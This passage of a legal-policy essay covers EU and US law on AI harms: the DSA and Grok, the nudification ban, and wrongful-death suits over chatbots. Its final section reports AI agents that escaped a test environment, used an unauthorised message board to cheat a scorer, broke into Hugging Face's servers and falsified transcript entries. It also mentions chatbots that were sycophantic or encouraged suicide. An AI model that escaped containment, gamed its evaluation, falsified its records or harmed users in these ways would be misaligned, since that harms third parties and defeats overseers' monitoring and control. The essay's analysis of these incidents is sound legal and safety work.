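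Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three published yearly reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. Vergnolle studied the legal and technical links between the two services and concluded that Grok, which comes in three variants, is either part of X or one of its "related systems". Either way, X should have included it in the reports.

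The first report probably predates Grok's arrival on X, so the later two matter most. Neither mentions Grok, which is strong evidence about the yearly duty but doesn't show whether X sent the Commission a separate report before the launch. The published versions may also leave out confidential material, which the Commission can demand to see.

Vergnolle also found problems in what the reports did cover. They treated protecting minors mainly as a matter of checking users' ages and controlling their access to the platform. Age checks would not protect a child who has no account but whose photo a stranger uploads to Grok. One report acknowledged that people who spread child sexual abuse material evade controls, yet rated the spread of such material a "low risk item". Vergnolle says that Grok generated at least 23,000 such images. The Center's sample doesn't support so firm a statement, because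 the figure is an estimate and some images that the Center counts as sexualised pictures of children may not meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. Even a tenth of that number would contrast sharply with the "low risk" rating.

The proceedings were still open in early December 2026, and the Commission appears to have published no preliminary findings about Grok. The Commission could order interim measures if X made no significant changes, or accept binding commitments from the company (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*).

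Data protection authorities are also examining X's preparations. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (May 2026) described investigations in Ireland and the UK and a warning from Italy's regulator. The Irish inquiry covers whether X built data protection into its system's design and carried out the required impact assessment. Those duties do not depend on having 45 million users, so they can also apply to small services that process people's photos.

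### How the Commission judged Meta's risk reports

On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced preliminary findings that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. Meta had written about this risk, but *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) criticizes both the company's analysis of the risk and its measures against it.

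The Commission found that Meta had not properly assessed how likely and how severe the harm was. Meta had also paid too little attention to tactics that scammers used repeatedly, such as AI-generated videos in which public figures seem to have grown rich from an investment. A company therefore has to study how fraud works on its own service, not just name "fraud" as a risk in its report.

To assess the measures, the Commission compared Meta's first four yearly reports. Meta had identified the risk, but the risk remained largely unchanged from one report to the next, and the company had not learned from experience. It lacked adequate ways to detect fake accounts that posted scam advertisements in bulk, and users had no adequate tools for reporting scams.

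The Commission used outputs as evidence against Meta's processes, pointing to millions of deceptive advertisements that people in the EU had seen billions of times. It drew on public research, Meta's answers to its questions, and complaints passed on by the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators. It did not have to prove that Meta was liable for any particular advertisement. The suggested remedies also concern Meta's methods and include verifying advertisers, training reviewers and exchanging warnings with banks.

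X would fare badly under the same approach. Its yearly reports apparently contain no analysis of Grok. To assess X's measures, the Commission could ask who tested the editing feature with photos of real people before launch, and what X did once the first complaints arrived. Staffing would also matter. Vergnolle cites press reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when Grok had tens of millions of users.

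But the approach is slow. Public pressure changed Grok's account in two weeks, while the Commission opened the Meta case in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings. Meta can now inspect the file and reply before any decision. The Grok case was ten months old in early December, so its lack of a result is not unusual, though that does not help the women in the pictures.

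### ChatGPT as a search engine

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, making it the first AI chatbot in the Act's strictest category. OpenAI had reported an average of 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU over the six months to March, more than three times the threshold for designation. The company has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, so there are no risk reports to judge it by yet.

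Calling ChatGPT a search engine is awkward. Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, notes that ChatGPT writes answers rather than only finding and ranking web pages, which raises questions about how to assess those answers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, defend the designation. The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites", and ChatGPT has done this since it gained access to the web. People can also make it their browser's default search engine. OpenAI has treated it as a search engine in its reports under the Act since 2024.

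The definition also allows results in any format, which makes it easier to include written answers. Every search engine under the Act must also be an intermediary, and it is harder to explain why ChatGPT is one. Courts in Munich and Berlin already disagree about whose content Google's AI Overviews are. In a defamation case, OpenAI might cite the designation to argue that it only passes on what others have written. That argument should fail, because the designation adds duties based on a service's size and does not decide who is responsible for a particular sentence.

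The more practical dispute is over which parts of ChatGPT the DSA covers. Many conversations never involve a web search, and the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine compare it to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its private messages. They see two ways for the Commission to look beyond search. The chat function could count as a "related system", the term Vergnolle relies on for Grok. Even if it does not, the model behind the search answers is part of how the search function works, so OpenAI would have to consider how it trained that model and how the model selects and cites sources.

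The dentist's case shows why a narrow reading would be a mistake. The false accusation would come from a covered function if ChatGPT searched the web to answer the man's question, but it might not if the model answered from what it learned in training. The man may not notice the difference, and the accusation would hurt the dentist just as much either way. A risk report that measured false accusations only in search-based answers would miss those made when the model has no source to check, which may well be more common.

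Even a broad reading would not give her a reliable way to complain. Article 16 applies to hosting services, and the Act does not settle whether search engines are hosting services. OpenAI may therefore have to analyse the risk of false accusations across millions of users without having to offer her the reporting procedure that a small web forum must provide.

Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request OpenAI's data to study systemic risks and check whether the company's measures against them work. A researcher could use this data to measure how often ChatGPT invents crimes. AlgorithmWatch is already using the same right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. OpenAI must also publish a record of the advertisements it shows in ChatGPT.

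### The ban on nudification tools

While the Grok case continued, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to prohibit systems that create realistic images, videos or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. It also prohibits systems that create child sexual abuse material. Both prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover, if that is higher.

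A provider breaks the ban by offering a system whose purpose is to make such material. It also breaks the ban by offering a system made for other purposes if anyone can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Safeguards mentioned in the regulation include cleaning training data, training the model to refuse, filtering, detecting abuse and handling reports. Under the regulation, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely.

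For a general image generator, the ban is partly a rule about process. A single nude picture would not prove a violation, and a provider with good safeguards could defend itself with its test results. The provider of a purpose-built undressing site cannot use that defence and needs a reliable way to obtain and demonstrate the consent of the person in the picture.

The ban also does not cover realistic pictures of partly undressed people if no intimate parts are visible. Many of the bikini pictures that the Center for Countering Digital Hate counted would therefore be lawful under it, although they may violate other laws. The ban was not yet in force in January, so it cannot be used against X for what Grok posted then.

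A business that uses an AI system to make prohibited material also breaks the ban, but the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes purely personal use. Someone who uses AI to undress a colleague in a photo for private reasons would mostly be liable under criminal law instead.

The table compares how the two laws would treat similar pictures made today.

| Situation | Digital Services Act's systemic-risk duties | Nudification ban |
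|---|---|---|
| Grok's account on X posts a realistic nude of a real woman without her consent | X must have assessed and reduced the risk | Depends on whether Grok had adequate safeguards |
| The account posts her in an ordinary bikini | The same duties apply | Not covered |
| Grok's separate app makes the nude | Uncertain, unless the app counts as a system related to X | Depends on Grok's safeguards |
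| A small site that exists to undress people makes it | No duties for the site, but large app stores and search engines must assess the risk of spreading it | Prohibited |

### Was a new ban necessary?

Vergnolle doubts whether Europe needed another law when it had not yet enforced the Digital Services Act. The objection is strong for Grok's account on X, because X already had to assess and reduce the risk, and a company that ignored those duties might ignore a ban as well. Even under the new regulation, the assessment of an AI system that is part of a very large platform starts with the risk analysis, measures and audits under the Digital Services Act, although the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, can still investigate violations of the ban.

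The objection is much weaker for small undressing sites. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reports that the ten most-visited ones received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Even if every visit had come from a different person, together they would be far below the 45 million users at which the systemic-risk duties apply, so those duties could reach them only indirectly. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* says that on the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of such apps. Action by these companies can make the tools harder to find but can't make them illegal.

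The ban also helps victims, because the Commission says people can complain to the authorities or enforce it directly in court. Victims would not have to show that a company wrote a poor risk report, and in a case against a purpose-built site they would not need evidence of how the site trained its model.

The digital rights group EDRi (2026) accepts that the harms are real but argues that lawmakers rushed the ban and used the wrong procedure, since the AI Act already provides for regular reviews of its prohibitions. The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament added it in 2026. The timing of the guidance supports the complaint about haste, since the Commission had published only draft guidelines by the day the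 ban took effect, and they are open for comment until 8 January 2027. Unclear wording is therefore a concern, especially on what counts as adequate safeguards, but it does not justify leaving the sites alone.

Enforcement has started slowly. On the morning of 2 December, nine of the ten sites were still available in Germany and Italy. One day is too short to judge a ban, but the sites' safeguards suggest a longer-term problem. They seem to rely mostly on checkboxes and pop-ups that ask users to confirm they have consent, and an uploader's confirmation is poor evidence that the person in the photo agreed.

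Mantzarlis describes a test of ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a woman, chosen to avoid undressing a real person. No site rejected the picture because of its content, eight began to undress the woman without payment, and six displayed a nude result for free. The test could not prove that the sites broke the law, because the ban protects identifiable people and the woman did not exist. A site could in theory claim that it would have recognised and blocked a real person. To check this, regulators would need to see how the sites process photos, or test the sites with pictures donated by real people for the purpose.

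Some of these sites depend on larger companies. At least two sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba publishes for anyone to download. The ban applies to AI systems, so the site that offers the finished tool is a more obvious target than the model's developer. If a site closes, its owner can offer the same model at a new address.

Regulators face a different obstacle with Grok, because the new regulation lets them use information gathered under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If the Commission found an internal message in X's files warning that the safeguards did not work, the AI Office could not use it to prove a violation of the ban without the company's consent, even though the office is part of the Commission. It would have to obtain the evidence again through its own investigation.

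## American lawsuits over chatbot design

In the United States, people who sue a company can obtain its internal messages without a regulator's help. If their case survives a motion to dismiss (the company's early request to end it), both sides usually have to hand over relevant documents. Families who blame chatbots for a relative's death have built their cases around how companies designed, tested and released the systems, even when much of their evidence is a conversation with a chatbot.

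### Why claimants avoid suing over the words

Section 230, which shields online intermediaries from some liability, may block claims over content that someone else supplied. The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, limits damages claims as well as government bans. It allows some defamation claims, so Walters and Starbuck could sue over false statements about themselves. But a chatbot might contribute to a death through affectionate or accurate replies, and no similar exception clearly covers claims over such replies.

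Character Technologies runs the role-playing chatbot service Character.AI. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, the company argued in its defence that courts consistently dismiss negligence and product claims over harmful speech in the media, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide.

In a design-defect claim, the claimant argues that the chatbot, as a product, was unreasonably dangerous, for example because the company did not check users' ages. Lawyers had already made similar claims against social media and gaming platforms. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) cites a count of more than 2,700 lawsuits over the design of such platforms.

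### Does Section 230 cover text that a model wrote?

Section 230 protects a service only if the information came from "another information content provider". It defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information. A forum can point to the member who wrote a post, but OpenAI has nobody comparable to point to when ChatGPT composes a paragraph.

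A provider could argue that other people wrote the training data and the user wrote the prompt. Writing for Stanford HAI, Henderson suggested that this argument is plausible for a system that pieces together passages from other websites, as Google's search snippets do. The argument is much weaker for a chatbot that writes its own answer. In a Supreme Court case about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Neil Gorsuch said Section 230 would probably not cover generative AI, but the court did not decide the question.

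Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, anticipates the defence in her *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI. She argues that ChatGPT reasons and converses with users, unlike a passive store of other people's posts, and that OpenAI is responsible for creating the information it trains on. The argument about training is weak because strangers wrote most of that material. She would do better to stress that OpenAI's model generated the replies.

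Providers also have trouble using both defences at once. If OpenAI called a reply its own speech to gain First Amendment protection, it could hardly claim under Section 230 that somebody else had supplied it. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, points out that Character Technologies and Google avoided saying who published the text and relied instead on users' right to receive it.

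### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, allegedly became addicted to a Character.AI chatbot that played Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and fell in love with her. He died by suicide in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, where the founders had developed the underlying model before starting the company.

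Some of her allegations concerned outputs. The character exchanged romantic and sexual messages with him, and in their last conversation it encouraged him to "come home" to her. An output filter would probably have let that phrase through, because it is harmless in most conversations. Other allegations concerned practices. She alleged that the companies knew the risks but released the app to children without proper age checks, reporting tools or warnings. She also relied on Google's 2021 decision not to launch the model, after employees worried that people would read too much meaning into its text.

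On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. At this stage a judge assumes the claimant's account is true, so Conway decided only which claims could succeed if Garcia later proved her facts.

| Claim | Conway's decision | What Garcia still had to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | Could proceed for defects in the app, but not for ideas or expressions in it | That the design was defective and caused the death |
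| Negligence | Could proceed, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control | That they took too little care |
| Failure to warn | Could proceed, because Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app | That a warning would have reached her in time |
| Deceptive practices | Could proceed, because some characters claimed to be real people or therapists | That this misled users and was more than role play |
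| Google's liability as a maker of a component | Could proceed, because Google allegedly supplied technology and helped to integrate it | How much Google had contributed |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed, because the alleged conduct targeted the son and not his mother | |

Conway allowed the product claims only as far as they concerned alleged defects in the app, reasoning that the harmful conversations were possible only because of those defects. She did not hold that every chatbot is a product for all purposes.

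She also let the companies invoke their users' First Amendment rights but was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. According to Courthouse News, she wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". Goldman replies that stringing words together is what speech means, and that the real question is who is speaking. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticises the ruling.

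The critics have the better argument here, because the right to receive speech does not obviously depend on identifying an author who has a constitutional right to speak. Henderson cites a Supreme Court decision that stopped the Post Office from holding back foreign political propaganda that Americans wanted to read. But a right to receive chatbot replies would not settle whether a company may offer them to a 14-year-old without an age check.

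An appeal could have clarified this, but Conway refused in July 2025 to allow an early one. The free-speech organisation FIRE had tried to support the appeal, and its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) describes AI as "an integral and pervasive tool for communication".

Goldman also worried about the ruling on Google, because developers may stop letting other businesses build on their models if supplying a model is enough to make a company liable as a component manufacturer. But Garcia alleged that Google had also substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. A court could require that kind of involvement before holding a supplier liable.

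To prove her claims about practices, Garcia would have needed the records of Google's 2021 decision, tests of the app with teen accounts, parents' complaints, and any estimates of how many users were children. These records could also have helped the defendants. Goldman notes that Conway could not consider what Google or Character Technologies had changed after 2021. If they had fixed the problem that worried Google's employees, the claim that Google knew it was helping to distribute a defective product would be much weaker.

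Nobody will test that evidence in this case, because the parties announced a settlement in January 2026, as did the parties to similar cases in other states. The terms are largely undisclosed, although Rinkerman quotes a report that the companies agreed to add safety features for users under 18. Later claimants can cite Conway's reasoning, but other courts don't have to follow it.

### Raine v. OpenAI

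Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling his parents about them.

Their claims about development practices are more detailed than Garcia's. They allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to about a week to launch before a rival Google product. In October 2025 they also alleged that OpenAI had weakened its rules on self-harm before Adam's death, telling the model to continue conversations it was previously meant to refuse. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports another allegation, that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for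 conversations about self-harm. If true, this would make it hard for OpenAI to argue that blocking was technically impossible.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The referrals could help either side, because they show that the model often gave the recommended response but also that the system repeatedly detected a danger while the conversations continued. A jury would want to know whether OpenAI had any procedure for a user who received dozens of such messages.

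The family could prove shortened testing with the original test plan, the schedule OpenAI followed, and messages from staff who objected to the launch date. Dated versions of the model's instructions would show whether OpenAI weakened its rules. The family needs records from before Adam's death because American courts generally do not accept later safety improvements as proof of negligence. This may limit the usefulness of a blog post about planned improvements that OpenAI published on the day the family sued.

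To win, the family must show not only that OpenAI rushed the launch, but also that proper testing would have revealed this danger and that OpenAI could then have prevented the death. Several more weeks of tests on single replies might have missed a problem that appears only over months of conversation. The allegation that OpenAI weakened its rules is easier to connect to the death, because a court can compare the instructions in force at the time with the replies Adam received.

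The case also shows that a family may have to give up privacy to obtain a judgment. OpenAI (2025) says that it filed chat transcripts under seal and that the Raines later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

The allegations have not gone to trial. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that a judge agreed in February 2026 to coordinate Raine and 11 other California lawsuits. By July there were about two dozen, and the claimants' lawyers expected at least 50. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that the litigation could take years. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in October.

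### The Florida State University shooting

Joshi's husband, Tiru Chabba, was one of two people killed on 17 April 2025, when a student, Phoenix Ikner, allegedly opened fire on campus. Five others were seriously injured. Unlike Sewell and Adam, Chabba did not use the chatbot, so he had no opportunity to read a warning or stop using it.

Joshi alleges that Ikner talked to ChatGPT for months about his depression and about suicide, terrorism and mass shootings. ChatGPT advised him to see a therapist but also answered practical questions about weapons, when the campus would be busiest and how many victims would attract national news coverage. She says the conversations, taken together, would have led "any thinking human" to realise that he was planning an attack. According to her complaint, OpenAI either built a threat-detection system that failed or never designed the chatbot to recognise the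 threat.

Brown (2026) disagrees, arguing in *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* that the chatbot gave neutral information in response to questions that did not obviously show murderous intent. That may be true of many individual replies, but Joshi's case depends on the combination. A question about guns could come from a hunter, and a question about busy times could come from a student who wants a quiet lunch, but the two together are more worrying from someone who has spent months discussing massacres.

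OpenAI has asked the federal court in Tallahassee to dismiss the case. It says it could not have known about Ikner's plans and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that Joshi has answered that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. A survivor, Reese Gourley, filed a separate suit in August, according to *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026).

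OpenAI's answer leaves the word "known" somewhat ambiguous, because the company's computers processed every message but an employee may not have read any. Joshi therefore claims that OpenAI knew or should have known that Ikner was using ChatGPT dangerously and against its policies, and that it should have suspended his account. Her design claim doesn't require proof that OpenAI knew about Ikner in particular. It might be enough that the company could foresee that some users would plan violence and failed to take reasonable precautions. In *Garcia*, Conway based the duty of care on this kind of general risk.

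The records of Ikner's account would be the most useful evidence. If the software never flagged the account, Joshi would have to challenge the detection system. If the software flagged it and nobody looked, she could challenge the staffing or the review procedure. Her case would be strongest if an employee had read the conversations and decided to do nothing.

Florida prosecutors opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026 and have subpoenaed documents. The list, which Rinkerman reproduces, covers policies and training materials on threats, self-harm and reporting crimes to the police, including the dates of any changes between March 2024 and April 2026, as well as organisation charts and lists of employees. These would show what the rules were and who was responsible for them. The list does not include safety test results or the system's internal flags on Ikner's account, which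 would better show whether the rules worked.

### Florida's civil suit

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, in the first state lawsuit against the company. California has since sued over a break-in by OpenAI's agents. Florida's 83-page complaint presents the company's management decisions alongside tragedies involving ChatGPT, according to Florida Phoenix's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026).

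Florida's allegations about outputs include encouragement of suicide, help with violence and false information. Its main complaint about practices is that OpenAI released ChatGPT quickly despite internal and external warnings, while assuring families that it was safe. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, says that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings. Florida also alleges that the company collected children's data without meaningful parental oversight.

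Four of the ten claims rely on Florida's law against unfair and deceptive business practices. These claims let the state compare OpenAI's marketing with what the company knew internally. The complaint opens with a picture of OpenAI's webpage for parents, followed by the words "Not so." To support that rebuttal, Florida would need the research behind the safety claims, reports of harm to teenagers, and records of what managers knew when they approved the webpage. To prove that a general safety claim was misleading, the state would not have to show that a particular chatbot reply caused a particular death.

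Florida also wants civil penalties and restrictions on collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that the case moved to federal court, but a judge there returned it in September for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on whether Florida's allegations are true. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) thinks the suit will probably give other claimants a model to copy, whether or not Florida wins.

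Uthmeier has also pointed to Joshua Enneking, who died by suicide in 2025. The Capitolist's *Florida sues OpenAI* (2026) quotes Uthmeier as saying that OpenAI never alerted the authorities to Enneking's "imminent and specific plans". If Enneking stated his plans that clearly, it would be harder for OpenAI to argue that it could not have recognised the danger than it is in Ikner's case, where Joshi relies on a pattern across many messages.

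### What a duty to warn would require

Companies already have duties to warn about dangerous products. Rinkerman describes two executives who were sentenced in 2025 to more than three years in prison over dehumidifiers that could catch fire. They had seen test results and reports of fires but failed to tell the US product safety regulator for at least six months. A similar duty could require OpenAI to tell users and parents about a known weakness in ChatGPT. The company could meet that duty without reading anybody's conversations.

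A provider's duty to warn the police about a user is much harder to establish. American law generally does not require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime unless a special relationship exists. In *Tarasoff* (1976), the California Supreme Court found such a relationship between psychotherapists and their patients. A therapist who realises that a patient seriously threatens another person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. But a therapist has a limited number of patients and is trained to assess them, while an AI provider may have hundreds of millions of users it has never met.

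The provider would first need software that checks conversations for threats, including earlier conversations if the danger appears only over time. Trained staff would read what the software flagged and decide whether it was an emergency. If it was, they would have to identify the user and contact someone who could help.

In a hypothetical example, 200 million people use a chatbot in a week, of whom 200 are planning serious violence. The software finds 90% of the planners and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users, so staff receive the private conversations of 180 planners and about 200,000 innocent people. Even if the staff recognise all 180 planners and clear 99% of the others, the provider will report about 2,000 innocent people to the police that week, or roughly 11 for each planner. Some will be novelists or frightened victims of abuse. A visit from armed police could harm them,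 and fear of such a visit could stop others from asking for help.

Plaintiffs describe chatbot memory both as a missing safeguard and as a source of harm. Joshi lists "persistent memory" among the safeguards OpenAI should have used, because a system that remembers old conversations could notice a developing threat. Florida complains that ChatGPT remembers users and collects sensitive information about them to create a false personal bond. Garcia (2025) told the US Senate that chatbot memory "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". A provider could keep separate records for safety and for personalising replies, but it would still store the conversations.

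In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a voluntary alternative that lets adults name a trusted contact. The company may notify that person if its software and trained reviewers detect a serious risk of self-harm. This respects users' choices and shows that human review is possible. But it would not have helped Chabba, because it does not cover violence against others and someone planning an attack has no reason to sign up.

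A duty to act on what a provider actually knows would be easier to justify than a duty to search every conversation. In April 2026 a California woman told a court that ChatGPT was feeding her ex-boyfriend's delusions about her and that he used it to harass her. The judge temporarily ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI could comply without monitoring other users.

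However, a duty based only on knowledge rewards companies for not looking for threats. Courts could reduce this incentive by also requiring providers to make reasonable efforts to detect explicit, serious threats, without holding them liable for every attack they failed to predict. Under that rule, if the allegations are accurate, the provider would have had a stronger reason to intervene with Enneking than with Ikner. A legislature would be better placed than a jury to define what providers must report and what happens to the data afterwards. Uthmeier is seeking a law on chatbots that participate in crimes, but Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* describes a proposal focused on fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring of companies.

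### Is a design claim a speech claim under another name?

Goldman thinks the distinction in *Garcia* between the app's design and its content is "illusory". He argues that designing an app is a form of expression, and that nobody can discuss a chatbot's defects without discussing what it writes. He cites *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which a court in Illinois rejected claims that the gaming platform Roblox was addictive. The court considered "addictive" little more than another word for "engaging".

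Goldman also argued that an app cannot be defective for lacking age checks, because the First Amendment prohibits the government from requiring them online. That claim became too broad in June 2025, a month after *Garcia*, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography websites. Courts still have to decide whether that ruling extends to general chatbots.

Reason's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty* defends Conway's treatment of product claims, although it argues that AI-generated content deserves free-speech protection. A court can decide whether a company checked ages, tested a model with teenagers or ignored an internal warning without judging whether any message was acceptable. In *Raine*, for example, a jury can determine without reading a transcript whether OpenAI planned months of tests and did one week.

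But the jury will have to read the transcripts later, when the family tries to prove that the missing tests contributed to Adam's death. This does not turn the whole case into a speech claim, since the messages would be evidence of what happened and the company's liability would rest on its decision not to test. The court would have to instruct the jury carefully, because jurors who have just read a distressing conversation may blame the company for the words whatever they think of the testing.

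Joshi's list of missing safeguards includes independent audits and a pause before release when tests reveal a danger, neither of which controls what ChatGPT writes. The list also includes stronger output filters and measures against flattery, which do control its replies. A court should be much more cautious about ordering those, or awarding damages because a company lacked them.

Flattery is the hardest example to classify. Joshi alleges that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. Emails could prove how the company responded to those warnings, which is a development practice. But to decide whether the model was defective, a jury would have to decide how often a chatbot should contradict its users, and about what.

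## OpenAI's agents and the break-in at Hugging Face

Most of the American lawsuits arise from conversations with a chatbot. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's systems harmed another company without any customer prompting them. OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction. Hundreds of them got out of the closed test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

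OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" it, but this seems to be loose wording. If OpenAI's account is right, rules on content served to users would not have applied, because there was no customer's prompt to screen, no reply to block and no user to warn that answers might be wrong. China's Interim Measures, for example, would not cover such a test.

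Process rules usually treat testing as a precaution against later harm. Here the test caused the harm, so a rule that only required OpenAI to test its models would not have protected Hugging Face.

### What METR's investigators examined

OpenAI let three outsiders, who took no payment, study the incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research group. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that OpenAI arranged conversations with staff and gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning that the models wrote out as they worked.

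Almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined. That week, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The newspaper says the attack lasted six days, while California says two and a half. The longer figure may refer to the whole period the investigators studied.

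The agents were taking a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym. Within four hours they found a general way to cheat, but they wrongly expected the automatic scorer to fail them if the cheating was obvious. The motive that appeared most often in their written reasoning for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. The investigators found only rare signs that the agents meant to deceive people. A model's written reasoning may be incomplete, but it is far better evidence of why the agents acted than anything Hugging Face could have collected. It also suggests that the test conditions, which OpenAI controlled, helped cause the attack.

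The transcripts needed checking because agents had deliberately falsified entries in more than 96 of them. The investigators describe the falsified entries they saw as trials that were easy to notice, and they found no case of an agent successfully altering the main record. A court that relied on these transcripts would also want assurance that agents had not altered that record.

The investigation was much narrower than a court's inquiry into negligence would be. OpenAI's agreement with the investigators excluded how well its safeguards worked, how much damage was done, the quality of its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. It also left out OpenAI's disclosures at a security conference that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May and that a compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. The investigators did not see OpenAI's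 technical report before publication and did not check its claims. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings.

A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation after imposing such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested making it compulsory after sufficiently severe incidents. The criticism is fair about the safeguards. On the agents' behaviour, Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note.

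### What only OpenAI's records could show

Hugging Face could tell from its own logs that somebody had entered its systems, when, and which files they reached, but not what the agents were supposed to be doing or what OpenAI knew beforehand. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Its computers had been recording the agents' work for days, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company did not know what the agents were doing.

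| Question for a court | What outsiders know | Records that would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI have a warning? | Agents had used similar message boards since May | Alerts from May to July, and what staff did about them |
| Were the precautions reasonable? | California alleges that OpenAI removes some safeguards during experiments | The test plan, the list of missing safeguards and the reasons for removing them |
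| Was this a rare failure? | California says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing | The full list of incidents, and OpenAI's definition of losing control |
| Did managers knowingly accept the risk? | California alleges that the company put growth before safety | Messages about whether to run or stop the test |

The dates matter most for the first question. If staff noticed the message boards in May, OpenAI will struggle to call the July attack a surprise. If staff found the boards only while investigating the attack, the criticism is that monitoring was poor, and California would have to show that a reasonable developer would have looked sooner.

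State governments soon tried to secure such records. Republican attorneys general formally demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence, according to Park at the news site Forkast. California served a subpoena at the end of September, according to its Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

### California's lawsuit

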